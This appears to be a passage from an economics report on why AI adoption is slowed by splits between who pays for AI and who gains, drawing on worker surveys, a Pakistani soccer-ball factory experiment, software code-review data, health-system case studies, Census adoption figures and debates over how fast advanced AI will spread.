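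The effect on sales is surprisingly large. Seven per cent of a working month is about 11 hours, more time than 29 fewer queries could have saved. Staff may have used the assistant better once they stopped trying to reach a target number of queries. The branches that switched early may also have had better managers, although sales had followed similar trends in both groups before the change.

### What workers keep of the time they save

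The medical-device company had to force employees to try its assistant partly because employees had little to gain from it. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) measured how much workers gain from AI. It linked a late-2024 survey of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, such as accounting, teaching and software development, to official records of their pay and hours.

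Chatbot users said they saved 2.8% of their working hours on average, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3–7% of the productivity gain reached workers' pay. At that rate, a worker earning $60,000 who became 2.8% more productive would earn about $50 to $120 more a year.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a later version of the study, followed the same kind of records to December 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT. Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users, but they had already done so before chatbots existed. The estimates ruled out an average effect on pay of more than 2%. That still allows a 1.4% pay rise, which would give workers half the gain from a 2.8% time saving. Stronger evidence is that even people who said they saved more than an hour a day got no detectable pay rise.

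In the survey, 85% of users said they moved the saved time to other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. Their employers therefore seem to get most of the time, but it is not clear that they get more output. An hour moved from writing emails to attending meetings may add very little. Humlum and Vestergaard had data on firms' finances only up to 2022, so they could not check whether firms that adopted chatbots sold more.

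Many workers started using chatbots without a pay rise. Even where the employer offered no encouragement, tool or training, about 41% had used one at work, perhaps because it made the job easier. Where the employer provided all three, 93% had used one, and 28% used one daily, compared with 7% where it provided none. Employers that invest in AI probably differ in other ways too, but the pattern fits the idea that workers adopt AI for their own convenience and need a further reason to build their work around it.

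Workers who save time with AI also have a reason to hide it, because their employer might respond by assigning more work or cutting jobs. In Microsoft and LinkedIn's 2024 *Work Trend Index*, a survey of 31,000 people in 31 countries, 52% of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks, and 53% worried that using it for such tasks made them look replaceable. In a 2025 survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, 57% of employees said they hid their use of AI and presented its work as their own.

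People also hide AI use for other reasons, such as fear that they are breaking a company rule or that colleagues will think them lazy, so these figures do not measure how many are protecting their free time. But an employer who does not know which tasks AI has made faster cannot spread the method to other employees or plan around it.

### The soccer-ball experiment

Workers can also use what they know to stop a technology from spreading. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) documents this in Sialkot, Pakistan, where 135 firms made about 30 million soccer balls a year.

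A standard ball has 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels. Cutters stamp them out of sheets of artificial leather with a hand-held metal die under a hydraulic press. Hexagons fit together without gaps, but pentagons do not, so cutters typically wasted 20–24% of the sheet when cutting pentagons. Atkin and colleagues designed a die that staggers the pentagons, so a cutter gets more than 270 from a sheet instead of about 250.

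The saving on material came to about 1% of the median firm's total costs. The new die slowed cutters down, at least while they learned to use it, but their pay was less than 1% of the cost of a ball. Even if pentagons took twice as long to cut, the median firm would still save 0.8% of its costs, or about a tenth of its profit. It would recover the cost of switching in 43 days.

In May 2012 Atkin and colleagues gave the die to 35 firms chosen at random, its value in cash ($300) to another 18, and nothing to 79. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 firms given the die had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. One of the firms given nothing had also made that many with the die.

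When the researchers asked firms why they had not adopted the die, the most common answer was that employees resisted. More than 90% of the firms paid cutters by the piece, so a cutter slowed down by the die earned less, while the owner kept the saving on leather. Some cutters misled owners about how useful the die was. The one adopter that had received nothing from the researchers was among the largest firms in the city. It bought 40 dies and paid its cutters a monthly salary plus a bonus.

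A cutter earned about $150 a month. If pentagons took up a third of the cutter's time and the new die doubled that time, the cutter would finish a quarter fewer balls and lose about $37 a month. The median owner could cover this loss and still gain about $150 a month per cutter. Most firms had not made such a deal, even though owners and cutters worked in the same building.

In September 2013 the researchers ran a second experiment with the 31 of the 35 firms that were still in business. They reminded 16 of them about the die and offered another demonstration. They gave the other 15 the same reminder and explained the conflict over pay to the owner. They also offered $150 to one cutter and $120 to one printer in each firm, roughly a month's pay, if the two could show the owner that they knew how to use the die. (Printers had to adjust their work slightly too.)

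| Second experiment | Firms in group | Had not yet adopted | Adopted within six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 16 | 13 | 0 |
| Reminder and payment offer | 15 | 13 | 5 |

Eight of the 13 firms offered the payment accepted it, and five began to use the die. In the other group, one firm adopted it in the following six months. The numbers are small, but if the offer had made no difference, all five early adopters would have been in the group offered payment only about one time in fifty. The payments came to $270 per firm, less than the median firm would save in three weeks.

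The payment may have worked both because it compensated the cutter for a slow start and because the cutter had to demonstrate the die in front of the owner, who could then see how well it worked. Atkin and colleagues argue that the money did more than subsidise the cost of switching, which was too small to explain why so many firms had refused a free die. They could not tell whether owners had never thought of changing how they paid cutters or had found it too much trouble.

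Most AI tools speed workers up, so a worker paid by the piece would often welcome them. But workers have to spend time learning a new tool before they see any benefit. A one-off payment, such as a month's pay, could compensate workers for that time. It would do little for a worker who expects AI to eliminate their job, because they would lose many times that amount.

### When saved time becomes a colleague's work

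Part of the time one worker saves with AI becomes extra work for someone else. In the Danish survey, 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot said chatbots had given them new work, mostly dealing with their students' use of AI.

The best measurements come from software development. In June 2025, the company that He and colleagues studied gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests each completed. The number opened per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and attributed a rise of about 46% to the developers' own use. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at about the same time in early 2026, and AI may or may not have caused it.

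The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold because more people were also writing code, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The company made up the difference with AI review, which rose from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%, while the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Human reviews also became thinner, and the share of pull requests with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

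Engineers who wrote the code gained from this arrangement because the company's target counted pull requests but not the time colleagues spent reviewing them. Chargeback for tokens would not have corrected this, since it does not bill an engineer for a reviewer's hour. Engineers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes, so there was no sudden fall in quality. He and colleagues point out that the share of reversed changes would not capture slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

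They also found that pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than others of similar size, but did not go through more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-written code. The results differ on the number of rounds, but both mean more work for the reviewer.

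AI could in principle take over the extra reviewing too. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews with developers, found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulty of handling more code. But the interviews suggested that overload leads teams to use AI reviewers, so the tools might help and still be most common where the problem is worst.

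A bottleneck in review limits what the company gains from faster coding. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared AI users with similar developers who did not use it. The number of code changes that developers saved rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, by a cumulative 140% once developers also used interactive agents, and by a cumulative 180% with agents that work on their own.

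Much less of this extra coding reached users. The 180% rise in coding came with about 50% more projects and 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not increase.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a weak-link model, in which the slowest step holds back the rest. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. This number measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and 0.25 is low. In the standard formula with that elasticity, and with equal weight on coding X and human work H, output is

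Y = (0.5X⁻³ + 0.5H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If coding rises by 180% and human work stays the same, output rises by 24%. Unlimited coding would raise output by only 26%, so better coding tools alone would add little from this point. The equal weights are this report's simplifying assumption, but the 24% is close to the 30% rise in releases. The company would gain more from freeing reviewers' time, but the reviewers' own budget or targets may give nobody a reason to do it.

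### Should workers bear some of the cost?

If staff overuse AI because the company pays for it, the company could pass some of the cost on to them. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model mathematically when this would help. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among projects. Each project takes some time to set up, and the worker then chooses how many more hours, t, to spend on it. AI raises the project's chance of success by doing part of the work.

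Suppose set-up takes one hour and a project succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−a−t), where a is the contribution from AI. A worker with 100 hours chooses t to maximise the number of successes,

(1 − e^(−a−t)) × 100/(1 + t).

The company earns r from each success but also pays a price p for AI on every project, so it would choose t to maximise

[r(1 − e^(−a−t)) − p] × 100/(1 + t).

The worker ignores p, so they try too many projects and spend too little time on each. The table shows an example with r = $100 and a = 0.5.

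| Invented example | Extra hours per project | Projects tried | Successes | Company's profit if AI costs $10 a project | Profit if it costs $15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.15 | 47 | 31.8 | $3,178 | $3,178 |
| AI, worker chooses the hours | 0.36 | 74 | 42.4 | $3,505 | $3,137 |
| AI, company chooses the hours at a $10 price | 0.54 | 65 | 42.0 | $3,549 | |
| AI, company chooses the hours at a $15 price | 0.63 | 61 | 41.5 | | $3,233 |

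When AI costs $10 a project, the worker's overuse costs the company $44, but AI is still well worth having. At $15, AI would raise profit by $55 if the worker spent more time on each project, but it lowers profit by $41 as the worker actually uses it. The split between who pays and who benefits therefore makes AI unprofitable for the company, even though the worker achieves more successes with it than without it.

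Qi and Wang find that a company can raise its profit by passing the whole cost of AI to workers when AI is cheap or the company uses a small model. When AI is expensive, workers who had to pay for it would stop using it, so the company should pay more of the cost itself. Workers who overrate AI put in even less effort, and if they overrate it enough, they can achieve less than they would without it. These results come from a theoretical model with no data on real companies, so they show the direction of the incentives but not the size of the losses.

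Another approach is to reward results. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) proposes giving employees a share of the value of work that passes a check, with a penalty for passing off defective work as finished. Its evidence comes from AI agents that stood in for employees on SWE-bench, a test of real software problems. Agents told to get correct results at the lowest cost used far fewer tokens than agents told to use as many as possible, and they solved slightly more problems.

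In the comparison, the extra tokens did not improve results on these tasks. But the researchers told the wasteful agents to be wasteful, so the comparison can't tell us how people would respond to a bonus. SWE-bench also checks answers automatically at almost no cost. In a company, a colleague often has to check them, so a bonus for verified results would add work for reviewers, who are already the bottleneck.

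## How much of the delay comes from the split and not from other obstacles?

Strict regulation, an old computer system or a shortage of skilled staff can hold back AI even where the buyer keeps all the savings. Looking at organisations that both pay and benefit can help separate the effect of these obstacles from that of the split. If the split is the main cause of delay, these organisations should adopt AI well before others, especially when a tool replaces work that other providers bill for.

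### Did integrated systems adopt earlier technologies sooner?

Kaiser Permanente is the best-known American example of an integrated system. Its insurance arm collects premiums and funds the group's own hospitals and salaried doctors, so an avoided admission saves Kaiser money. The Veterans Health Administration (VA) runs hospitals for military veterans on a budget from Congress. It employs its doctors and often treats patients for life, so it can also benefit from savings that take decades to arrive.

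The VA and Kaiser were both early to adopt electronic records. Nearly all VA hospitals used them by about 2000, whereas Jha and colleagues (2009) found that fewer than one in ten other American hospitals had even a basic system, on a strict definition. Kaiser finished equipping its hospitals in 2010, the year before the HITECH payments began. But both organisations are large and centrally run, and the VA's own programmers had been writing its software since the 1980s, so keeping the savings may not be the only reason they were early.

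Remote monitoring is a better test because it replaces visits. The VA expanded a programme that monitored chronically ill patients at home from about 2,000 people in 2003 to 31,570, or roughly 0.6% of its patients, at the end of 2007 (Darkins et al., 2008). Medicare introduced its main billing codes for remote monitoring only in 2019, and about 55,000 people, or 0.09% of those it covers, received the service that year. The VA's rate of use was therefore about six times as high, twelve years earlier. VA patients tend to be sicker, which explains some of the gap but probably not most of it.

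Kaiser's record on high blood pressure supports the same conclusion. Jaffe and colleagues (2013) found that Kaiser's Northern California region raised the share of its diagnosed patients with controlled blood pressure from 44% in 2001 to 80% in 2009, while the average among American health plans rose from 55% to 64%. It did this partly by replacing some doctors' appointments with short, free checks by medical assistants, a change that would have reduced a fee-for-service practice's income. The program didn't use AI, but blood-pressure software is now meant to automate this kind of care.

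Adoption can also stall in integrated systems. In 2018 the VA ordered a commercial replacement for its ageing record system, and in 2023 it halted further installations after five sites because of safety and reliability problems.

### The same AI tools in different systems

*2025: The State of AI in Healthcare* (Yap, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a report by the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures, describes Kaiser's rollout of AI scribes across 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices, its fastest introduction of any technology in over 20 years. Kaiser earns little from billing a visit at a higher level, so a hospital evidently doesn't need that extra revenue to want a scribe. But like other Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser does have a billing motive to record more diagnoses. In January 2026, Kaiser affiliates agreed to pay $556 million to settle allegations that they had claimed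 for invalid diagnoses, without admitting the allegations.

The VA has the same reason as Kaiser to save its doctors' time, yet it was still piloting AI scribes in 2025. In England, general practices receive most of their income per patient and keep any time they save. In April 2025 NHS England, the body that then ran the health service, set out the safety and data-protection checks that scribes must pass. Two months later it warned that staff were using products that had not passed them, so willingness to pay was apparently not the constraint there.

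Mammography allows a closer comparison. In Denmark, Sweden and England, two people read each scan and public bodies fund the screening, so the payer benefits when software saves time.

The region around Copenhagen, which funds and runs its hospitals, began using AI in routine breast screening in November 2021. The software scores each mammogram, and one radiologist instead of two reads those with low scores. Lauritzen and colleagues (2024) compared about 60,000 women screened before the change with 58,000 screened after it. Radiologists' reading work fell by a third, the number of cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women, and fewer women had to return for further tests. Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, which a private company runs for the region, replaced one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram with AI in 2023.

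England had the same incentive as Copenhagen to use AI in breast screening but required more evidence first. In a review for the UK National Screening Committee, Freeman and colleagues (2021) judged the evidence too weak. In the larger studies they examined, 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist. In February 2025 the government announced a trial with nearly 700,000 women. Routine use in England will therefore start at least several years after Copenhagen's, although neither has a large split between who pays and who benefits.

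The English NHS also removed most of the cost of AI for chest scans. In 2023 it set up a £21 million fund to buy AI that helps radiologists read chest X-rays and CT scans. Ramsay and colleagues (2025) at University College London followed 66 hospital trusts that were due to use it. Contracting took four to ten months longer than planned, and in June 2025, 18 months after the contracts should have been complete, 23 of the trusts were still not using the tools on patients. Staff were too busy to help introduce the tools, the software had to fit many different old IT systems, and some senior clinicians worried about who would be accountable for a missed diagnosis.

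| System | Tool | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente | Scribes | 40 hospitals and more than 600 offices by 2025 |
| VA | Scribes | Pilots in 2025 |
| Copenhagen region | Mammography | Routine use from November 2021 |
| Sankt Göran, Stockholm | Mammography | Routine use from 2023 |
| English NHS | Mammography | National trial announced in 2025 |
| English NHS | Chest X-rays and CT | 43 of 66 funded trusts by June 2025 |

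The Danish case fits the prediction by Fooken and colleagues that salaried doctors will resist automation less than doctors paid per reading. It is only a weak test, because a radiologist still reads every mammogram. In the United States, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, removing a reader would mean letting the software work alone.

### Splits inside national systems

Even in a tax-funded health system, costs and savings can fall in different budgets. In England, when a general practice pays for software that prevents a hospital admission, the hospital or the local health board gets the saving. Software that flags more suspicious chest X-rays gives the radiology department more CT scans to do, while the benefit of an earlier cancer diagnosis appears in another department's results or in the patient's longer life. The national fund for chest AI also bought licences for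 a limited period, after which trusts would have to pay for them.

Sweden divides care between regions, which run hospitals, and municipalities, which look after elderly people at home. When a municipality was slow to arrange home care, the region used to pay for the hospital bed. Since 2018 the municipality has had to pay the region if patients who are ready to leave stay more than three days on average. For a similar reason, Denmark has made municipalities pay part of the cost of their residents' hospital treatment. These rules suggest that a single public payer is not enough to remove a split.

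### What the survey of accountable care organisations measured

The American survey that seemed to show weak adoption even among organisations with better incentives is limited evidence. In *Provision of Digital Health Technologies for Opioid Use Disorder Treatment*, Miller-Rosales, Morden and colleagues (2023) sent a survey to 505 organisations with Medicare or Medicaid ACO contracts between October 2021 and June 2022, and 276 replied. Opioid use disorder affects an estimated 2.5% of Americans, far fewer than high blood pressure or diabetes.

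The survey asked about three kinds of digital tool, none of which it described as AI. Of the organisations surveyed, 34% used at least one. Remote therapy and symptom tracking was the most common (27%), followed by online peer-support groups (15%) and software that delivers a course of behavioural therapy (9%). "Use" could mean very little, since most of those offering remote therapy only referred patients to an outside service, and only 7% of all organisations provided it themselves.

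Staff and systems mattered a great deal. Three-quarters of the respondents whose organisations used a tool had an addiction specialist, compared with 19% of the others. After adjustment for other differences, organisations that reported financial barriers to treating mental illness and addiction were no less likely to use a tool. One result does fit the split hypothesis, which is that ACOs led by doctors' groups, which have no admission fees to lose, were about 13 percentage points more likely to use a tool than those led by hospitals. But few of these tools directly threaten a hospital's income, so the gap may have another cause.

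Payment probably mattered for the therapy software. The company behind reSET-O, the survey's example, went bankrupt in April 2023, and its chief executive blamed insurers for refusing to pay. An ACO that receives only part of any saving has a weak reason to pay for the software instead.

The survey's main weakness as a test is that it included only organisations with ACO contracts. *Accountable Care Organization Hospitals Differ in Health IT Capabilities*, an older study of a different technology, makes the missing comparison. It matched three American surveys from 2013 and 2014 and found that hospitals in ACOs had adopted more health IT than other hospitals, particularly systems for patients to use and for exchanging records. The split hypothesis predicts this difference, but hospitals with good computer systems may also have been more willing to join an ACO, which depends on tracking patients'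 costs. *Growth in Health Information Exchange With ACO Market Penetration* calls the early evidence mixed on whether ACOs encouraged providers to exchange records.

### Are hospitals ahead of other industries?

American health care seems full of split incentives, yet Yap and colleagues reported that 27% of health systems had adopted AI in 2025, compared with 9% of American companies. If both numbers measured the same thing, they would be hard to reconcile with the claim that split incentives slow adoption.

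The 27% and 9% figures come from different surveys. The 27% is from Menlo's poll of more than 700 health-care executives in August and September 2025, and it counts only AI tools made specifically for health care. According to eMarketer, the organisation also had to hold a paid commercial licence for a tool to count. Menlo invests in companies that sell AI to hospitals. The 9% is from the US Census Bureau, which asked a sample of all employers, most of them very small, whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services".

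On the Census measure, health care was slightly behind. TechTarget's *Healthcare AI adoption lags behind other sectors* cites a research letter that put AI use among health-care firms at about 8.3% in 2025. In November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau broadened its question to AI use in "any" business function. The second column of the table below combines figures from the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) with the health-care figure from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* by the consultancy Kent Applied, which compiles results from the same survey.

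| Industry | AI used in producing goods or services, 2025 | AI used in any business function, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 23.2% | 39.7% |
| Finance and insurance | 11.6% | 33.9% |
| Health care (2026 figure includes social assistance) | 8.3% | 21.9% |
| All employers | about 9% | 19.8% |
| Retail | not given | about 14% |

Reported AI use in health care moved from just below the average to just above it. Much of that change may come from the new question's wording, which picks up office work such as billing. Reported use in finance, which also has a lot of paperwork, rose almost threefold, while use in the information sector rose 1.7-fold. This fits the pattern in which hospitals adopt administrative AI first. The survey cannot confirm it, because AI use also grew everywhere during those months and only about one business in ten answered the 2025–26 supplement (Bonney, Breaux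 and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*).

A health system employs thousands of people, so large companies are a fairer comparison than all employers. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI in September 2025, and about 30% by February 2026 under the broader question. The 27% for health systems lies between the two. Health systems may still have been ahead in buying specialised tools, but the threefold lead mostly reflects differences in what each survey counted.

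By early October 2026, 27.6% of health-care and social-assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6% of all employers. Later that month, the bureau replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its survey question to comply with an executive order. In the first two rounds after the change, the gap between health care and other employers was less than half a percentage point. Kent Applied also found that nursing and residential homes used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care.

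Other counts give very different totals. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of American businesses paid for AI in September 2026. But *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that this figure, 55.9%, comes from payments by businesses in the transaction data of Ramp, a financial-technology company, so it doesn't represent all employers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. None of these totals measures how much of a sector's work AI does.

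Workers' own use of AI is a useful check, because a nurse can open a free chatbot without the hospital buying anything. In a Gallup survey in late 2025, 41% of health-care workers used AI at work at least occasionally, compared with 46% of all employees, and 13% used it daily, compared with 12% (Becker's Hospital Review's *Employee-leader AI use gap persists*). EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026) reports a Census survey from March 2026 in which the largest gap was in using AI to generate ideas. Hospital payment rules can hardly explain that gap. Health workers' caution about patient data, or the time they spend on physical tasks, would explain it better.

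### Do businesses without a split adopt sooner?

In Willison's figures for October 2026, 23% of firms with one to four employees used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least 250. The split hypothesis predicts that the smaller firms should adopt AI sooner, because their owners usually control the budget and keep the savings, while in large companies one department often pays for another's gain.

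British data suggest that large businesses lead in adopting AI but not in using it extensively. The ONS, the UK's national statistics office, found in June 2026 that 28% of businesses with fewer than ten employees used AI, compared with 49% of those with at least 250. Among these users, 17% of the smallest businesses and 9% of the largest used it extensively, which works out to about 5% of all the smallest businesses and 4% of all the largest. The figures are a rough guide, because large firms count as users if any part of the company uses AI, and they were much more likely to be unsure how extensively they used it. But the figures are consistent with the idea that a split between who pays and who benefits limits depth of use more than first use.

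Insurers are another comparison because they both pay and benefit when they buy software to process their own paperwork. Yet Yap and colleagues found that only 14% of insurers had adopted AI made for health care, about half the rate of health systems. Insurers took an average of 11.3 months to buy AI, up from 9.4 for ordinary IT, while health systems took 6.6 months, down from 8.0. The insurers' part of the survey had only about 120 respondents and did not cover general-purpose or older AI, but its results don't suggest that organisations buy quickly just because they keep the savings.

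### What organisations name as obstacles

The ONS asked British businesses what had delayed or prevented their use of AI in the previous three months. Among those with at least ten employees, 41% reported no obstacle. Lack of expertise was one of the most common obstacles, reaching about 18% among businesses with 100 to 249 employees. Between 7% and 14% named cost, depending on their size, and fewer named regulation, employees' concerns or a lack of suitable products. The survey covers mainly private businesses, so it provides little evidence about hospitals, where regulation and liability matter more.

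Yap and colleagues report that leading health systems look for mature technology, low risk to patients and quick returns, and treat cost as secondary. Wanting low risk gives them a reason to choose billing software over clinical AI regardless of who benefits, while wanting quick returns gives them a reason to avoid tools whose savings go to an insurer. The paper's spending figures don't show which preference matters more. Scribes and coding tools made up about three-quarters of the $1.4 billion counted, but the count covered administrative categories and left out AI for diagnosis.

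A workshop that PHTI held in November 2025, before the one on payment, listed clinicians' confidence, clear legal liability and payment as conditions for widespread adoption, without ranking them. Its example of blood-pressure treatment also shows why payment cannot yet be the only constraint. Most products were at the first two of the example's four levels of autonomy, where a clinician approves every change. The fourth level, in which software starts and adjusts prescriptions alone, was hypothetical. The FDA had cleared no such product, so hospitals could not buy one. Payment may still discourage developers from building one.

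Pilots are common, but large deployments are rare. *Closing the Gap Between AI Pilots and Payoff* (2026), based on a survey and interviews with more than 60 technology leaders at health systems, found that only 4% had scaled AI with measurable results. A split between who pays and who benefits could explain this low figure, but so could failed pilots or hospitals that never measured the outcome.

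A more basic problem is that obstacle surveys rarely identify the split as a cause. A manager who rejects a tool because the insurer would get the savings may well tick "cost" or "no business case". *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (Ali, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 15 technology leaders and specialists at environmental, humanitarian and development organisations, reports poor data systems, a lack of in-house expertise and inertia. But it also cites earlier research showing that funders prefer projects with low overheads, which makes it hard for charities to pay for basic IT. A survey can therefore record a skills shortage when a charity lacks technical staff because of what its funder chooses to pay for.

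Survey respondents can also overstate the effect of the split. A vendor or hospital executive may blame payment rules when doctors don't trust the product. Surveys are therefore better for identifying obstacles than for measuring how much delay each one causes.

### Why the delays do not simply add up

Even perfect data would not give each cause a fixed share of a delay, because the time saved by removing one obstacle depends on whether it overlaps with the others. Suppose a hospital needs four years to establish that an AI tool is safe, and the price takes three years to fall far enough for the hospital, which keeps only part of the gain, to buy it. If the two periods start together, the hospital adopts the tool after four years. Ending the split would save no time, and instant proof of safety would save one year. If the hospital starts its safety checks only after the finance department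 agrees to buy, adoption takes seven years, and ending the split would save three.

England's mammography programme resembles the first case. Its payer already keeps the savings, so a better payment rule would have done little while the evidence was in doubt. The blood-pressure programme at Mass General Brigham may be closer to the second, because the hospital had no lasting way to earn money from it and so had little reason to solve the remaining staffing and software problems.

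Evidence from integrated systems suggests that a split explains a large part of the delay for care that replaces billable visits, where the VA and Kaiser were far ahead. It explains much less of the delay for tools that fit into existing work. Organisations with little or no split still took 18 months to several years longer to adopt these tools than they had planned or than their neighbours took. That is about as long as the two years by which HITECH is estimated to have sped up adoption of electronic records. No study has yet estimated either share as a percentage.

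### A study that could separate the causes

Medicare has created one opportunity to separate the effect of the split from that of other obstacles. In January 2026 it began the Transforming Episode Accountability Model (TEAM), which makes hospitals in 188 areas responsible for what Medicare spends on certain surgical patients up to 30 days after they leave the hospital. Medicare chose the areas partly by lottery. Hospitals in those areas gain from software that prevents a readmission, while hospitals elsewhere usually gain less or lose a fee. Both groups buy from the same companies under the same federal rules.

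Researchers could compare the share of TEAM hospitals and other hospitals that adopt readmission software. They could use scribes as a check, because TEAM should barely affect whether hospitals adopt them. In an invented example, 24% of TEAM hospitals and 15% of others adopt the readmission software, while 72% and 71% adopt scribes. Subtracting the one-point gap for scribes from the nine-point gap for readmission software leaves about eight points that payment would account for. The analysis would have to adjust for the lottery, which gave some kinds of area a higher chance of selection. Hospitals could also avoid any risk of losses in the first year, so early results would probably understate the effect.

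TEAM changes only payment, so it can't show how much liability or old software matters. A randomised trial could test all three at once. A funder would offer hospitals the same clinical tool and, for each hospital, toss a separate coin for each of three kinds of help: money to replace lost fees, insurance against claims over the tool's errors, and engineers to connect it to the hospital's records. This makes eight groups, from hospitals that receive no extra help to those that receive all three kinds.

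Each hospital contributes to all three comparisons, so the trial can be fairly small. If 10% of hospitals adopted without a given kind of help and 20% with it, a trial of about 400 hospitals would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing whether the obstacles overlap, for instance whether money works only when engineers come with it, would take about four times as many, or 1,600 of the country's roughly 6,000 hospitals. The soccer-ball experiment in Pakistan took the same approach with 31 firms, but it tested only one kind of help, and that help had an unusually large effect.

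Besides purchases, the trial would need to track the share of eligible patients whose care uses the tool a year or two later, since a hospital might accept free engineers, install the software and then leave it switched off. Researchers should also survey clinicians separately from managers, because money paid to the hospital may never reach a doctor who loses visits.

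## What do these frictions imply for forecasts of how fast advanced AI spreads?

A trial with a few hundred hospitals could measure the delay for one kind of care. Forecasters need to know how long a whole economy takes to put a new AI capability to use, and they disagree about it. Some economists expect AI to add about one percentage point a year to productivity growth, while some technologists expect the economy to be growing by 30% a year by 2040. Both groups expect AI models to keep improving, and they differ mainly over what happens once a capable model exists.

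### The case for slow spread

The best-known argument for slow spread is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity and the internet, whose effects were huge but took decades to arrive. They separate the invention of a method, such as the large language model, from the building of products that use it, people's adoption of those products, and the changes that organisations and laws then need. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention does not speed up the others by the same amount.

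In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, with the phrase "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but its effect depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users opened one on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor think people's habits change slowly but fairly predictably. They think changes that need many parties to act together are less predictable, and point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology.

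The ChatGPT example is weaker support than it looks. The source that offers it also reports that use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 chose a model for the user automatically. OpenAI had removed a year-old barrier by redesigning its product, but a similar redesign would not help a hospital that loses admission fees.

Their position has moved a little since. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. In November Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called advanced AI transformative and expected capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still thought that people and organisations would set the pace. They also argued that anyone who names a bottleneck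 should then ask whether it can be eased, for example whether clinical trials that hold back new drugs could run faster. On this view slow spread is partly a policy choice, which fits payment rules better than the comparison with electricity does.

### The case for fast spread

The opposing argument is that capable AI lacks the limit that slowed the spread of earlier machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that factories that kept adding machines eventually ran short of people to run them, but AI that can do the workers' jobs removes that constraint. It would also speed up research, including research on robots, which would then help build more robots and factories. The paper acknowledges that people would have to build the first general-purpose robots, so this expansion would start gradually.

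In a hospital or an office, advanced AI could speed adoption mainly by making integration easier. Older software required specialists to connect it to existing records, and staff had to learn new screens. An AI system that uses a computer as an employee does could work with the old screens, read the manual and do much of the connecting itself. Integration costs can stop a buyer that keeps only a small share of the gain, so lowering them could shorten delays more than a further cut in the price of a model would. Lower integration costs would not make up for fees the buyer loses by adopting AI.

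Many who hold this view also expect very fast growth. Kapoor and colleagues call the view technological determinism, a label few of its supporters would choose, and attribute it to AI company chiefs who predict a century of progress within a few years. More careful versions allow for obstacles, and the dispute is then about how many of them a sufficiently capable AI can remove.

### Growth models with weak links

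Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has tried to quantify the obstacles. He uses the weak-link idea that Demirer and colleagues applied to software, and illustrates it with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which a faulty seal destroyed in 1986 although almost everything else on board worked. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes his comparison with computing. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to compute.

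A simple formula shows the effect. Suppose a share *a* of the economy stands still while productivity in the rest rises X-fold. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, twice the value that Demirer and colleagues estimated for coding, output becomes

Y = 1/[a + (1 − a)/X].

Software makes up about 2% of American output. If it became unlimited and free while the rest of the economy stayed the same, total output would rise by only about 2%.

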